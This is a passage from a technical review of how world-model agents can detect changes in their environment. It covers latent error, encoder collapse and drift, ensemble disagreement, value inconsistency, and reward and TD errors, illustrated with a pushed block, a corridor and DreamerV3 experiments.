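In practice, a robot also lacks matched pairs, because it sees only one outcome of each push and has no copy of the scene in which nothing changed. It can compare the error with its own recent errors in the same room, which removes some of the variation between scenes, but the pushes are no longer matched if someone switches on a lamp between them. Matched pairs are available when someone is choosing between several generated videos of the same scene. Internò and colleagues used their measure in this way and raised a video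 generator's score on a physics benchmark from 50.0% to 64.5%.

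## When can latent error change although the world has not?

Latent error has no fixed scale, because further training can change the encoder as well as the predictor. The error can therefore rise while the robot, the table and the block behave exactly as before, or fall to zero in a model that has learned nothing. Observation error, by contrast, is always the same for the same prediction and frame, because training can't alter the scale on which a camera records brightness.

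An agent that keeps training, such as the model car that learned to drive with socks on its wheels, changes its measure of error while using it. If an agent stops learning before it starts work, its measure at least stays the same, whether good or bad.

### Collapse

In a collapsed model, the encoder turns every frame into the same vector c and the predictor always outputs c, so the latent error is ‖c − c‖² = 0 at every step. If someone oils the table and the block slides past the target, the encoder still outputs c and the error stays zero. *SJEPA* (2026) states as a formal proposition that, without some constraint on the encoder, a model can reach the lowest possible prediction loss while keeping no information about what it observes.

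Min and colleagues produced such a collapse by removing the term in LeWorldModel's loss that prevents it. Latent error fell by more than four orders of magnitude, to about two millionths. Planning success fell from 92% to 2% on Push-T, from 88% to 40% on TwoRoom, from 56% to 18% on a task with a two-jointed arm, and from 74% to 48% on the cube task. Most of these figures come from a single test of 50 episodes, but success fell on all four tasks.

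Collapse can also be partial. If a latent vector holds the block's position and angle, and the angle is hard to predict, the encoder can lower the loss by setting the angle's coordinate to a constant. The block can then turn to any angle without raising the error. *AVL-JEPA* (2026) treats this selective loss of information about dynamics as separate from total collapse. The same incentive that leads an encoder to leave out windblown leaves can lead it to leave out features that a robot needs.

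### What the defences guarantee

Training can reduce latent error by moving the prediction towards the target encoding or by moving the target towards the prediction. Moving the target leads to collapse. A stop-gradient blocks that movement by treating the target as a constant, so training adjusts the encoder only through its effect on the prediction.

In *Understanding Self-Predictive Learning for Reinforcement Learning*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2022) proved that a stop-gradient prevents collapse in a simplified setting. Their encoder is a matrix Φ with one row for each state, and their predictor is also linear. If the predictor is always the best one for the current encoder, its remaining error is uncorrelated with the current encodings, because otherwise a better predictor would exist. The stop-gradient update changes Φ in proportion to that error, so Φᵀ(dΦ/dt) = 0 and the matrix ΦᵀΦ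 stays constant. This matrix holds the lengths of Φ's columns and the angles between them, so columns that start out different can't shrink to zero or merge. In 100 randomly generated environments, the columns started to merge when Tang and colleagues removed the stop-gradient or added noise to the predictor.

Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging State and History Representations*, extended the proof to models that use actions and past observations, and to slowly updated target encoders, which are copies of the encoder whose weights follow a running average of the original's. The proof still assumes linear networks. But in their experiments with ordinary networks on 20 small maze tasks, only the slow targets preserved the rank of the encodings, meaning the number of independent directions they occupy. With a plain stop-gradient, the encodings lost some of their rank.

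Ponce, Terver and colleagues (2025), in *Dual Perspectives on Non-Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning*, proved that in general neither slow targets nor a plain stop-gradient minimises the original prediction loss or any other smooth function. If training converges, it generally avoids collapse, but out of 10,000 runs in their linear simulations, 7% with slow targets and 18% with a plain stop-gradient ended at zero. They trained the predictor alongside the encoder and penalised large weights in these runs, so the results don't contradict the theorem of Tang and colleagues.

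*Drive vs. Decay* (De Melo Costa, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) presents a theory of partial collapse for a linear encoder that starts close to zero. In each independent direction, one force makes the encoding grow and another makes it shrink. A direction survives if the growing force is stronger, so the number of such directions limits how many features can emerge. Tests on more than 800 model configurations confirmed the predicted boundary. In this theory, a slow target changes how fast a direction grows but not whether it grows. The theory therefore doesn't explain why slow targets kept more rank in Ni and colleagues' mazes, though it covers only the start of training.

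A reconstruction term prevents total collapse by requiring the encoding to contain enough information to reconstruct the input, as the survey *From Alignment to Prediction* (2026) explains. But it protects a detail only to the extent that losing it raises the pixel error. Dropping the ball in Pong adds about 0.001 to the mean squared error, so an encoder can lose it with almost no penalty.

LeWorldModel uses a distribution regulariser called SIGReg, which projects each batch of encodings onto 1,024 random directions and penalises any departure from a Gaussian along them. A constant encoder produces a single spike in every direction, which raises the penalty. If every projection of a distribution is Gaussian, the whole distribution is Gaussian, so the test approximates a check on the full latent space. LeWorldModel did worse than two rival models on TwoRoom, the simplest task Maes and colleagues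 tested. They suggest that a point moving in two dimensions may not provide enough variety to fill a high-dimensional Gaussian.

SIGReg controls the overall distribution of the encodings but not what they represent. In *The Sense Paradigm for World Models* (2026), LeWorldModel and models with a slow target or a penalty on variance and covariance all avoided collapse but mixed tipped cups with upright ones in their latent spaces. A cup falling over might therefore hardly change the latent error of a model that passes every test for collapse.

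### Scale

If the encoder and the predictor both double their outputs, the squared error becomes ‖2ẑ − 2z‖² = 4‖ẑ − z‖². An alarm set at twice the usual error would go off at every ordinary step, although the predictions are as good as before. KL surprise avoids this problem because rescaling both distributions in the same way leaves their divergence unchanged.

Latent errors from separately trained models can also be on very different scales. *JEPA-TTT* (2026) reports errors over five predicted frames for models tested under the dynamics they were trained on. The error was 0.021 on the cube task and 1.274 on the two-jointed arm, but this sixtyfold gap doesn't mean the arm was sixty times harder to predict.

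*One-Step Prediction Fidelity Is a Poor Proxy for Planning Performance* (2026) compares latent error with the error in physical states decoded from the predictions. The correlation was 0.99 across twelve combinations of environment and model, mostly because both errors differed by orders of magnitude between environments. It was 0.85 across fifteen saved versions of Push-T models, but only 0.01 across single steps on Push-T. Average latent error can therefore be a reasonable guide to a model's accuracy even if the error at one step gives almost no information about how wrong the physical prediction was.

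### Drift

An encoder that keeps learning can also change its encodings without losing information. Suppose the latent state has two coordinates, and a certain push on a block always adds 1 to the first. The block's encoding starts at (2, 1) and ends at (3, 1). The predictor has learned this rule perfectly, so its error is zero.

Further training rotates every encoding by 10 degrees but leaves the predictor unchanged. The same starting frame now has the encoding (1.796, 1.332). The predictor adds 1 to the first coordinate and gets (2.796, 1.332), while the real outcome has the encoding (2.781, 1.506). The distance between them is 2 sin 5° ≈ 0.174, so the squared error has risen from 0 to 0.030. Under the old encoding, the error would have been the same if the block had slid 17% farther than predicted, so we can't tell from the error alone whether the encoding has rotated or the table is slippery.

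None of the training defences prevents the encodings from drifting. Under the theorem of Tang and colleagues, ΦᵀΦ stays fixed but the encoding of each state can change. SIGReg's target, a Gaussian with equal spread in all directions, is unchanged by rotation. Ponce and colleagues trained video models in the style of V-JEPA for 300,000 steps, and the weights never settled, though the constant learning rate may be part of the reason. A predictor that trains along with the encoder can adjust to the drift. The danger is greatest for parts that don't adjust, such as a frozen predictor or a store of old encodings.

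Nijjer (2026), in *The World Model Remembers, the Actor Forgets*, measured this kind of mismatch in a DreamerV3 agent that learned a series of maze tasks. When Nijjer froze the actor after the first task and trained the world model on the second, the actor's score on the first task was 0, 0 and 0.07 in three runs, although it had been competent when frozen. The world model was no longer training on old data, so it had probably forgotten the first task as well as changed its encodings. In other runs, where the agent kept all its old data, the reward head still detected success in an earlier task as well as before, but the encodings had drifted enough to make an old, frozen actor choose worse actions. Nijjer measured rewards and actions rather than latent error, but a frozen predictor would receive the same shifting inputs.

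### Checking the measure

An agent can test its model on recordings. Before deployment, it stores a few hundred or a few thousand transitions, each consisting of a frame, an action and the next frame. From time to time, it re-encodes the stored frames with the current encoder and computes the current model's error on them. The recordings don't change, so any change in this error must come from the model. The table compares this check with ordinary latent error and three other checks.

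| What the agent monitors | Encoder collapses | All latents double | Encoding rotates, predictor doesn't | World changes, model not yet retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent error on new frames | falls to 0 | quadruples | rises | may rise |
| Latent error on stored transitions | falls to 0 | quadruples | rises | unchanged |
| New error divided by latent variance | becomes unreliable | unchanged | rises | may rise |
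| Rank of the encodings of stored frames | falls | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged |
| Error of a separate frozen model | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged | may rise |

The stored-transition check takes little memory or compute. A thousand transitions with two 64 by 64 colour frames each take up about 25 megabytes, and each check requires encoding 2,000 frames. The agent has to store frames rather than encodings, because old encodings would go out of date. It also has to keep these frames out of its training data, or the model may memorise them. The check covers only the recorded situations. If the error rises on new frames but not on stored ones, the world may have changed, or the agent may have reached an unfamiliar situation.

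A model's error on old recordings can also rise after a real change, such as stronger gravity, once the model has retrained on the new dynamics. In that case the error on new frames rises first, whereas drift should raise both errors together.

Si and Qin (2026), in *Continual-learning rules shape representational drift*, used stored inputs to track drift in networks that classified images or performed simple cognitive tasks. One network learned 18 tasks in a row while practising the old ones. Its accuracy stayed at 95% or higher in almost every test, but the correlation between its early and late activity on the same inputs fell to 0.59. Holding old encodings in place reduced drift in the image classifiers but also made them worse at learning new tasks.

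An agent can instead correct drift afterwards. *Beyond Single-Model Optimization* (2026) describes an agent that re-encodes its stored behaviour after every encoder update and recalculates the scale of its latent space. If the encodings have only rotated, Procrustes alignment can find the rotation that best maps the new encodings of stored items onto the old ones. *When Embedding Models Meet* (2025) reports that this worked better than an unrestricted linear map on successive versions of a movie-recommendation model. In the two-dimensional example, alignment would bring the error back to zero, but it can't restore a feature that the encoder has dropped.

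Dividing the prediction error by the variance of the latents takes almost no compute and cancels a change of scale. The variance is best calculated on stored frames, because a real change in the world can make new encodings more varied, and dividing by their larger variance would hide part of the increase in error. Dividing each coordinate's error by that coordinate's own variance can also magnify noise in coordinates that hardly vary. The result then depends on how features are spread across the coordinates, and *I Act Therefore I Am* (2026) points out that preventing collapse doesn't determine this.

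Rank is useful for detecting collapse, but the ordinary rank still counts a direction that has almost vanished. De Melo Costa and colleagues instead use the effective rank, exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ), where pᵢ is the i-th singular value of the matrix of encodings divided by the sum of all the singular values. With four equal singular values, the effective rank is 4. If one has 97% of the total and the others have 1% each, the effective rank is about 1.2, although the ordinary rank is still 4. Neither measure shows which feature was lost, and a model that doesn't distinguish tipped cups from upright ones can still have a high rank. Checking for a particular feature requires labeling stored frames and testing whether a probe can still read the feature from the encodings.

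The last option is to keep a frozen encoder with its own frozen predictor and use the pair only as a monitor. This requires running a second model, and the monitor may continue to raise alarms after the main model has adapted to a change. The monitor also can't learn to represent anything new.

Curiosity research gives some idea of how much a fixed encoder loses. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) rewarded agents only for latent prediction error and noted that this reward shifts whenever the features change. They compared features learned during play with fixed features from an untrained random network. Agents with learned features scored higher than random play in 75% of Atari games, and agents with random features did so in 70%. Learned features beat random features in 55% of games. Learned features also appeared to transfer better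 to new levels of Super Mario Bros., which matters for a monitor because it too has to work in situations its encoder hasn't seen.

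## Can a model tell from its own predictions, before the outcome arrives, that the world has changed?

Latent error can be computed only after the push that caused it, one step too late to stop that push. Ensemble disagreement can be computed before the push. If the models predict different results, at least one of them must be wrong. But agreement doesn't show that they are right, because they can all be wrong in the same way.

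### Why models disagree, and why they stop

Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues (2020), in *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models*, define disagreement as the variance of the predictions:

D(s, a) = (1/(K − 1)) Σₖ (μₖ(s, a) − μ′)²

Here μₖ(s, a) is the k-th model's prediction of what follows action a in state s, and μ′ is the average of the K predictions. If three models predict that a block will stop 40, 44 and 48 pixels from the edge of the frame, the average is 44 and the disagreement is (16 + 0 + 16)/2 = 16, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 4 pixels. Sekar and colleagues used five small networks that predict the encoding of the next frame.

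The networks start from different random weights and receive the data in different orders, so their predictions differ until they have enough data to determine the answer. Suppose each network estimates the average brightness of a pixel of television static from its own n frames. The estimates then have a variance of (1/12)/n, which is about 0.008 after ten frames and 0.00008 after a thousand, while the prediction error stays at about 0.083. RIQN's ensemble can't signal a change before the outcome arrives, because its score requires that outcome.

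### Seeking disagreement or avoiding it

*Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement* (2019) rewarded agents for reaching states where their models' predictions disagreed. Plan2Explore, built by Sekar and colleagues, uses a Dreamer-type world model to look for such states. It trains its policy on imagined trajectories, so it can head for places that should still be new when it arrives. After exploring without rewards, it learned new tasks in imagination and almost matched a Dreamer agent that had received rewards throughout. *InDRiVE* (2025) uses the same kind of reward to train world models for driving.

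Other methods, from offline reinforcement learning, use uncertainty to keep an agent in familiar situations when it can learn only from a fixed set of recordings. *MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) divides all combinations of state and action into known and unknown. An imagined trajectory that reaches an unknown combination moves to a state called HALT, where it receives a penalty at every later step. In practice, according to *A Survey on Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a combination counts as unknown if the largest distance between any two models' predictions exceeds a threshold. For the three predictions above, that distance is 8 pixels.

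Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, subtract a penalty from the reward instead:

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λu(s, a)

The term u estimates the model's error, and λ sets the size of the penalty. The policy can then take a few risky steps and return to familiar states if the reward is high enough. *Deep autoregressive density nets vs neural ensembles for model-based offline reinforcement learning* (2024) points out that MOPO originally used the largest noise level predicted by any member of the ensemble. Later researchers tried disagreement instead, though Khan and Šiljak list MOPO itself among earlier uses of disagreement. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) applies a MOPO-style penalty on model uncertainty to policies for real robots.

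Yu and colleagues proved that the penalised return is never higher than the true return if u is at least as large as the model's true error everywhere. A change in the world can break this condition without changing u. If the oil on a table is invisible, the robot computes the same u for its first push as it would on a dry table, although the true error is larger. Offline methods don't normally have to deal with this, because they assume the policy will run in the environment that produced the recordings.

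Any signal available before the outcome can depend only on past observations, the planned actions and the networks themselves, so it can't react to the first push on the oiled table. It could react to later pushes if recent frames show the block sliding too far and the networks use that evidence.

### A slippery floor and a change of lighting

Khan and Šiljak tested whether disagreement reacts, using DINO-WM on Push-T. DINO-WM predicts only latent states, so they trained a probe to read the block's position from them. They define physical error as the distance between the position read from the prediction and the block's true position in the simulator. On held-out frames, the probe was off by 2.7 pixels. The frame is 512 pixels wide, and the arms of the T-shaped block are 30 pixels thick.

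The experiment compared 200 pairs of runs. Both runs in a pair had the same starting state and actions, but in one the world changed partway through. At each step, the three predictors received the last three real frames and predicted the next encoding. The table shows how many times larger each signal was in the changed run than in the unchanged run.

| Change | Physical error | Latent error | Disagreement |
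|---|---|---|---|
| Slippery floor | 2.79 | 2.08 | 0.77 |
| Friction between pusher and block | 1.45 | 1.30 | 1.07 |
| Block shoved 80 pixels, at the step of the shove | 11.2 | 5.08 | 1.00 |

On the slippery floor, the physical error nearly tripled while disagreement among the predictors fell by almost a quarter. Disagreement rose most, to 1.13 times its usual level, when Khan and Šiljak changed the lighting but not the physics. When the block was shoved, disagreement stayed at exactly 1.00 because the predictors' inputs were the same with and without the shove. Two steps later, when the frames showed the block in its new place, disagreement had fallen to 0.74. A fifth condition, a sluggish arm, affected none of the signals.

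Disagreement failed as an alarm for these changes, flagging changed runs less often than unchanged ones. With a threshold that flagged 5% of unchanged runs, it flagged 2% of runs on the slippery floor and 3% after the shove. Latent error flagged 85% of the shoves at the same false alarm rate. Yang's alarm also uses errors on real outcomes, and it detected both worn actuators and doubled gravity.

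Disagreement is usually higher when the block moves farther (a rank correlation of 0.57), which complicates the comparison. The block moved almost twice as far as normal on the slippery floor, so disagreement should have risen. When Khan and Šiljak compared only steps with similar movement, the fall in disagreement became larger, with ratios between 0.55 and 0.86 in five groups. In a separate test with steadily increasing friction, disagreement also appeared to fall, but the same check removed most of that fall, which had come from the block moving less.

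### What the predictors ignored

The encodings contained some trace of the change, so a complete loss of evidence in the encoder can't explain the result. Khan and Šiljak trained a classifier on the same three-frame windows that the predictors receive, and it separated the slippery floor from the normal one with an AUC of 0.77, though it may have relied partly on where the block ended up rather than how it slid.

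Khan and Šiljak then altered the predictors' inputs. On the slippery floor, the block typically moved 46 pixels and turned 17 degrees over the three frames. In one test, they replaced the two older frames with copies of the current one, which removed that movement from the input. The latent error of the original DINO-WM predictor fell by 2.5%, and the errors of the three new predictors rose by 2% to 3%. In another test, they replaced the two older frames with frames from a different run. Across the slippery and normal floors, this raised latent error by 6% to 65% and disagreement by 24% to 28%. The predictors were therefore using the older frames, but hardly used the block's movement between them.

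This is because the training recordings all have the same friction, and on the normal floor the block moves only while the pusher is touching it. The current frame and the action are then almost enough to predict the next frame, so working out the block's speed from older frames would barely reduce the training error. The predictor receives the pusher's speed as a separate input, so it doesn't need the older frames for that either.

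Ignoring the block's motion explains why disagreement didn't rise, but not why it fell. Disagreement may have fallen because a sliding block had often lost contact with the pusher. All three predictors had learned that a block stays put when nothing touches it, so they may have agreed closely on a prediction that was now wrong. Khan and Šiljak did not test this.

### Unfamiliar inputs and unfamiliar outcomes

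Statisticians distinguish two ways data can change. Let x be what a predictor receives, here the frames and the action, and y what happens next. In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs p(x) changes but the rule p(y | x) stays the same. New lighting is an example, since the frames look unfamiliar but each push has its usual result. In concept shift, the rule changes, though the inputs may look the same. A slippery floor is mainly a concept shift, since familiar-looking pushes have new results.

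Disagreement depends on how much of the training data resembled the input x, so it responds to covariate shift. It can still detect a consequential change that produces unfamiliar frames, such as a block with a new shape, but it misses a consequential change that looks normal. It also raises a false alarm when a cosmetic change looks strange.

Khan and Šiljak argue that a more varied ensemble wouldn't help, because no member can represent uncertainty about evidence that none of them uses. They did not train such an ensemble to test this. They expect that training on several levels of friction would solve this case, because tracking the block's motion would then improve the predictions. But something else would still be constant in the training data, and that might be what changes next. A more general approach is to estimate the current dynamics from recent experience. They cite a legged robot's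 controller that infers friction and payload from about half a second of the robot's movement.

The ensemble is the weakest part of the study because it had only three members, trained for about 5% as many steps as the original predictor. Disagreement usually shrinks with training, so the percentages of runs flagged might differ with a better-trained ensemble. The ratios should be more reliable because each compares a run with its twin, and the fully trained original predictor was also insensitive to the block's motion. Still, the experiment covers only one task, one type of world model and a simulator without randomness.

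### Predictions many steps ahead

Disagreement tracks prediction error better when the world hasn't changed. Over 9,400 one-step predictions in normal conditions, Khan and Šiljak found a rank correlation of 0.56 between disagreement and physical error. Disagreement identified the worst quarter of the predictions with an AUC of 0.80. Part of this correlation came from the block's speed, but it was still 0.41 with movement held constant. A planner could therefore use disagreement to avoid pushes that its model predicts badly.

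However, planners usually look many steps ahead, and by the fifteenth step the correlation between disagreement and error had fallen to 0.22. Pooling the steps would hide this decline, because error and disagreement both grow as the predictions extend further ahead. The step number alone ranked the pooled errors as well as disagreement did.

In some models, disagreement can fall as the error grows. In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) trained five-member ensembles on Dreamer-type models of four simulated robots and control tasks. They started 50-step imagined trajectories from states where disagreement was either very low or very high, then ran the same actions in the simulator and compared the body positions. The position error grew in both cases. Disagreement stayed low in trajectories from the familiar states, and in those from the unfamiliar states it started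 high but soon dropped to the same low level.

The likely cause is that the imagined trajectories drift towards states common in the training data. For example, if a running robot starts in an awkward pose, the model may soon predict that it is running normally again. All five members predict normal running well, so they agree, even though the real robot may still be stumbling. Normal running also earns more reward than stumbling, which is consistent with the models systematically predicting more reward than the same actions earned in the simulator. Berger and colleagues inferred the drift from two-dimensional plots of the latent states and describe that part of the evidence as qualitative. In Khan and Šiljak's tests of DINO-WM, by contrast, disagreement kept growing over 50 steps even as it became less informative.

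Imagined trajectories can also get the effects of actions wrong. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (Vakalis, 2026) compares how short pulses to a simulated two-legged runner's actuators changed its speed five steps later with the changes that three LeWorldModel models predicted. On a scale where 1 is perfect and anything below 0 is worse than predicting no effect, the models scored between −3.4 and −6.3. A probe could read the runner's current speed from their latent states, so the models represented speed but mispredicted how actions would change it.

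The overall change in the latent state still pointed in roughly the right direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.85 to 0.89. But the part corresponding to speed was almost unrelated to the real effect and about twice as large. An error averaged over the whole latent state could look acceptable even though the prediction that mattered was badly wrong. The failure was less severe in five predictors built on DINO encodings, which predicted almost no effect from the pulses. On a second task, only one of three LeWorldModel runs scored below 0.

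Vakalis also measured the disagreement among the five DINO-based predictors. Its rank correlation with latent error was 0.68 in situations produced by a policy trained for the task, but only 0.03 in the less familiar situations produced by random actions. Disagreement may still have been higher on average in those situations, but it no longer showed which predictions were worst. Even the 0.68 may overstate how useful disagreement would be on a robot, since Khan and Šiljak found that it ranked latent error far better than physical error. Combining disagreement with a measure of distance from the training data slightly improved the ranking for the DINO-based predictors. The same formula made the ranking slightly worse for LeWorldModel and for TD-MPC2, a model trained to predict rewards and values.

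### Imagined walking on a slippery floor

In *Imagined Rollouts Are Kinematic, Not Dynamic*, Schäfer, Moller and colleagues (2026) examined the motion a DreamerV3 model imagined for a simulated walking robot. They varied the friction under the robot from 0.1 to 1.7 times its normal value. At each setting, the model received the first five observations and imagined the rest of a 64-step sequence. For each time step, they measured how far the robot's height and vertical speed departed from the values expected at constant velocity. Footfalls cause such departures, so the measure should change when the robot starts to slip.

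In the simulator, the departures were roughly 40% larger at low friction than at normal or high friction, but in the model's imagined sequences they did not change significantly over the whole range. The real robot's average reward fell from about 650 at half the normal friction to about 200 at a tenth of normal. A planner relying on the imagined sequences could not have used this measure to tell that the robot was about to lose its footing.

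A model trained only at normal friction has no data showing how other frictions affect motion. Schäfer and colleagues therefore trained another model with a different friction in each episode, but its imagined motion was also flat across friction settings. The policy trained with this model walked well at every setting, so friction also had less effect on motion in the simulator. With only 20 runs per setting, the difference between the simulator and the model was no longer statistically clear.

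The more serious limitation is that the model saw only five observations, covering an eighth of a second and less than one stride. In the simulator, the effect of friction on this measure was clear only over the full 64 steps, so the opening frames may have contained too little evidence of slipping for any model to use. The results also don't fully support the paper's claim that the model merely extrapolates existing motion, because its imagined movements departed from constant velocity about 30 times as much as the real ones did over 64 steps. They do support the narrower conclusion that the imagined motion did not vary with friction. Schäfer and colleagues did not measure ensemble disagreement.

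### When caution leads a robot towards obstacles

Unfamiliar states aren't necessarily dangerous, even in a world that stays the same. In *Learning from World Feedback*, Wang (2026) simulated a robot that used 32 laser distance readings to cross an arena with eight fixed and four moving obstacles. The robot collided in 26% of runs when its planner had no penalty for disagreement, and in 34% when it had one. Disagreement was barely correlated with how close the robot was to a collision, and Wang suggests that the penalty steered it towards predictable paths, some of which ran close to obstacles.

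Penalising paths that came too close to an obstacle cut collisions to 1%, and a small network trained on past collisions cut them to 14%. The planner computed the distances to obstacles along paths the robot had not yet taken, and Wang defines them as predicted readings, despite presenting both methods as using signals from the world rather than from the model. The improvement may come less from avoiding the model's predictions than from using the ones relevant to collisions. It would also last only while those predictions stayed accurate.

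### Comparing a model with its value function

Filos, Vértes and colleagues (2021), in *Model-Value Inconsistency as a Signal for Epistemic Uncertainty*, measure disagreement about value instead of about the next state, and they need no extra models. An agent with a world model and a value function can estimate the value of a state in several ways. It can read the value directly, or imagine k steps, add up the discounted rewards and use the value function only for the state it reaches:

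V̂ₖ(s) = r̂₁ + γr̂₂ + … + γᵏ⁻¹r̂ₖ + γᵏV(ŝₖ)

An agent can estimate the value of a state by using its model to predict the rewards over the next k steps, then using its value function to estimate the return after that. If the model and the value function are both correct, the estimate is the same for every k. The standard deviation of the estimates across several choices of k is called the model-value inconsistency, and the agent can compute it before acting.

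When the block is three pushes from its target and γ = 0.9, the value function gives 0.81. One imagined push leads to a state worth 0.9, which gives 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and two or three imagined pushes also give 0.81. The four estimates agree, so the inconsistency is zero. If the block is instead in a corner that the training data never covered, the value function might give 0.3 while the model still predicts that three pushes will reach the target. The four estimates are then 0.3, 0.81, 0.81 and 0.81, with a standard deviation of about 0.22.

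Filos and colleagues tested the inconsistency signal in a 5 by 5 grid, leaving one corner out of the training data. Inconsistency was higher in that corner than in the visited cells, and disagreement among separately trained value functions showed a similar pattern. In five video games with many levels, inconsistency was low on the training levels and higher on new ones. As the number of training levels grew, inconsistency on the new levels fell and the agents' scores there rose. An agent using DreamerV3 or MuZero could compute this signal, but one using LeWorldModel could not.

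Filos and colleagues argue that the signal should ignore noise that doesn't affect the task, because every estimate is a value. Their main experiments don't test this with distractors or new lighting, and an unfamiliar image could still disturb the value function's output. In one experiment, they changed the dynamics by raising the grid world's randomness from 0.1 to 0.5. An agent that avoided inconsistent states remained robust, but the test did not require the signal to detect the change.

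Khan and Šiljak suggest model-value inconsistency as an alternative to ensemble disagreement, but on the oiled table it would fail for the same reason. The model and the value function both learned from a table with normal friction, so all four estimates for a block three pushes away would still be 0.81. Their agreement is even weaker evidence in a Dreamer agent, whose value function learns from trajectories that the world model imagines, including any mistake the model makes about where the block will stop.

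## What do reward errors and temporal-difference errors reveal that observation errors do not?

An agent can't tell from its value function that someone has oiled the table until it pushes something. After the push, it knows which state it reached and can compare that state's value with the value it expected. This comparison gives the temporal-difference (TD) error, which can be large when the camera records nothing unusual and zero when every pixel has changed.

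### A corridor with five states

Suppose an agent walks along a corridor from state 1 to state 5 and earns a reward of 1 when it leaves state 5, which ends the episode. With a discount factor of 0.9, the five states have values of 0.656, 0.729, 0.81, 0.9 and 1. Each state has a different picture on its wall, and the agent has learned to predict the pictures and the reward perfectly. The TD error, r + γV(s′) − V(s), is then zero at every step. Moving from state 3 to state 4, for example, gives 0 + 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.81 = 0.

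The table gives the errors at the step where each of three changes takes effect.

| Change | Observation error | Reward prediction error | TD error |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reward vanishes | zero | 0 − 1 = −1 | 0 + 0 − 1 = −1 |
| A trapdoor sends the agent from state 3 to state 1 | high | 0 − 0 = 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 0.656 − 0.81 ≈ −0.22 |
| Someone recolours the walls | high | 0 | 0 |

When the reward vanishes, the pictures still match the model's predictions, so an agent that monitored only observation error would keep walking the corridor without reward. With the trapdoor, the model predicts the picture in state 4, but the camera records the one in state 1. The reward prediction error is still zero because the agent expected no reward for that step, so only the TD error distinguishes the trapdoor from the new paint.

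The zero in the last row assumes that the value function still assigns the states their correct values. If recolouring state 4 makes the value function assign it an incorrect value of 0.7, the step from state 3 has a TD error of 0.9 × 0.7 − 0.81 = −0.18, almost as large as the trapdoor's.

The trapdoor's error of −0.22 also understates the damage. The agent can no longer reach the end of the corridor, so state 3 has lost its whole value of 0.81. The error is smaller because it relies on the old value of state 1, which is now wrong too. If the agent keeps its old values and goes round again, the same error recurs every three steps, and the discounted sum of these errors is −0.22 / (1 − 0.9³) ≈ −0.81. The same relation holds for any sequence of steps:

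Σₜ γᵗδₜ = G − V(s₀)

Here δₜ is the TD error at step t, G is the discounted return the agent actually receives, and V(s₀) is the return it expected at the start. Every intermediate value estimate appears twice with opposite signs and cancels, so the TD errors add up to exactly the difference between the actual and expected return. Observation errors have no such relation to the return.

### Four combinations of errors

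An agent with both an image head and a reward head can monitor the two errors together. Each combination of high and low errors suggests a diagnosis but does not prove it. Theories of the brain similarly separate state errors from reward errors.

| Observation error | Reward error | Likely diagnosis | Why it may be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Nothing important has changed | The change may be off the agent's route, or the affected reward may not be due yet |
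| High | Low | The change is cosmetic | A trapdoor gives the same result until the missing reward is due |
| Low | High | The reward or the goal has changed | A physical change may affect one sensor reading and disappear in the average |
| High | High | The dynamics have changed and the agent is doing worse | The agent may be misreading a new appearance, or may have entered an unfamiliar place |

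*A Practical Guide to Streaming Continual Learning* (2026) makes a related distinction between virtual drift, where observations change but the best action in each situation doesn't, and real drift, where the best action changes. In its example of real drift, a robot that used to be rewarded for touching an object is now punished for it. The object looks the same, so only the reward reveals the change.

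Researchers have built simulated tasks with this property. *Space-sampled Value Decay* (2026) uses a moon-landing game with two pads, where the target switches from one to the other. The target pad changes colour on screen, but the agent doesn't observe colour. It still learns of the switch fairly quickly, because its reward depends on the target's position. In a maze from *Minimum-Delay Adaptation in Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning via Online High-Confidence Change-Point Detection* (2021), the agent observes only its own coordinates, and its reward is minus its distance from a hidden goal, with a bonus near the goal. If the goal jumped from 3 units away to 7, the next reward would be about −7 instead of −3.

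Both kinds of error can be high even when the physics hasn't changed. Lomonaco, Culurciello and colleagues (2019), in *Continual Reinforcement Learning in 3D Non-stationary Environments*, trained agents to collect columns and avoid lanterns in a maze whose lighting, wall textures or objects changed. Lighting was one of the hardest changes, partly because it also altered how far the agents could see. An agent that can't see distant objects may need to search differently, so this kind of dimming is more than a cosmetic change.

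The high-low combination is the hardest to interpret, and the outcome depends on how the agent predicts reward. Steinparz, Schmied and colleagues (2022) encouraged agents to explore wherever their observation or reward predictions failed, in *Reactive Exploration to Cope with Non-Stationarity in Lifelong Reinforcement Learning*. Their reward model predicts the next reward from the current observation and action, and they note that this model adds no useful information when only the dynamics change. The trapdoor is such a case, since the agent still earns nothing for leaving state 3. A model that predicts rewards many steps ahead can detect the change.

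### Stronger gravity, a faulty elbow and a struck quadcopter

Domberg and Schildbach (2025), in *World Models for Anomaly Detection during Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Inference*, recorded both errors in trained DreamerV3 agents. At each step, the model predicted the next 16 observations and rewards. Once those steps had passed, Domberg and Schildbach calculated the reward error as

e = (1/16) Σᵢ |r̂ₜ₊ᵢ − rₜ₊ᵢ|

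where r̂ is a predicted reward and r the actual one. They calculated the observation error in the same way. In the corridor, an agent in state 3 would predict a reward of 1 on the third step. With the trapdoor it would receive 0, so the average error would be 1/16. Because the formula uses absolute values, it can't show whether the agent earned more or less than predicted.

In the first experiment, a simulated two-legged figure walked normally for 500 steps, with no notable reward error. Domberg and Schildbach then raised gravity by 50%. The figure dropped to its knees and kept falling when it tried to get up. The observation error rose with each fall, and the reward error also rose clearly.

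In the second, a robot arm had picked up a ball and was holding it at a target when they tripled the gear ratio of its elbow joint. The elbow then turned farther than the arm's controller intended, and the ball bounced around in its hand. The reward error rose sharply, and the observation error rose from about 0.4 to 1.0. But the observation error had already reached about 1.5 near the start of the run, when the arm was picking up the ball as usual. A fixed threshold on observation error low enough to catch the fault would therefore have raised a false alarm during the pickup.

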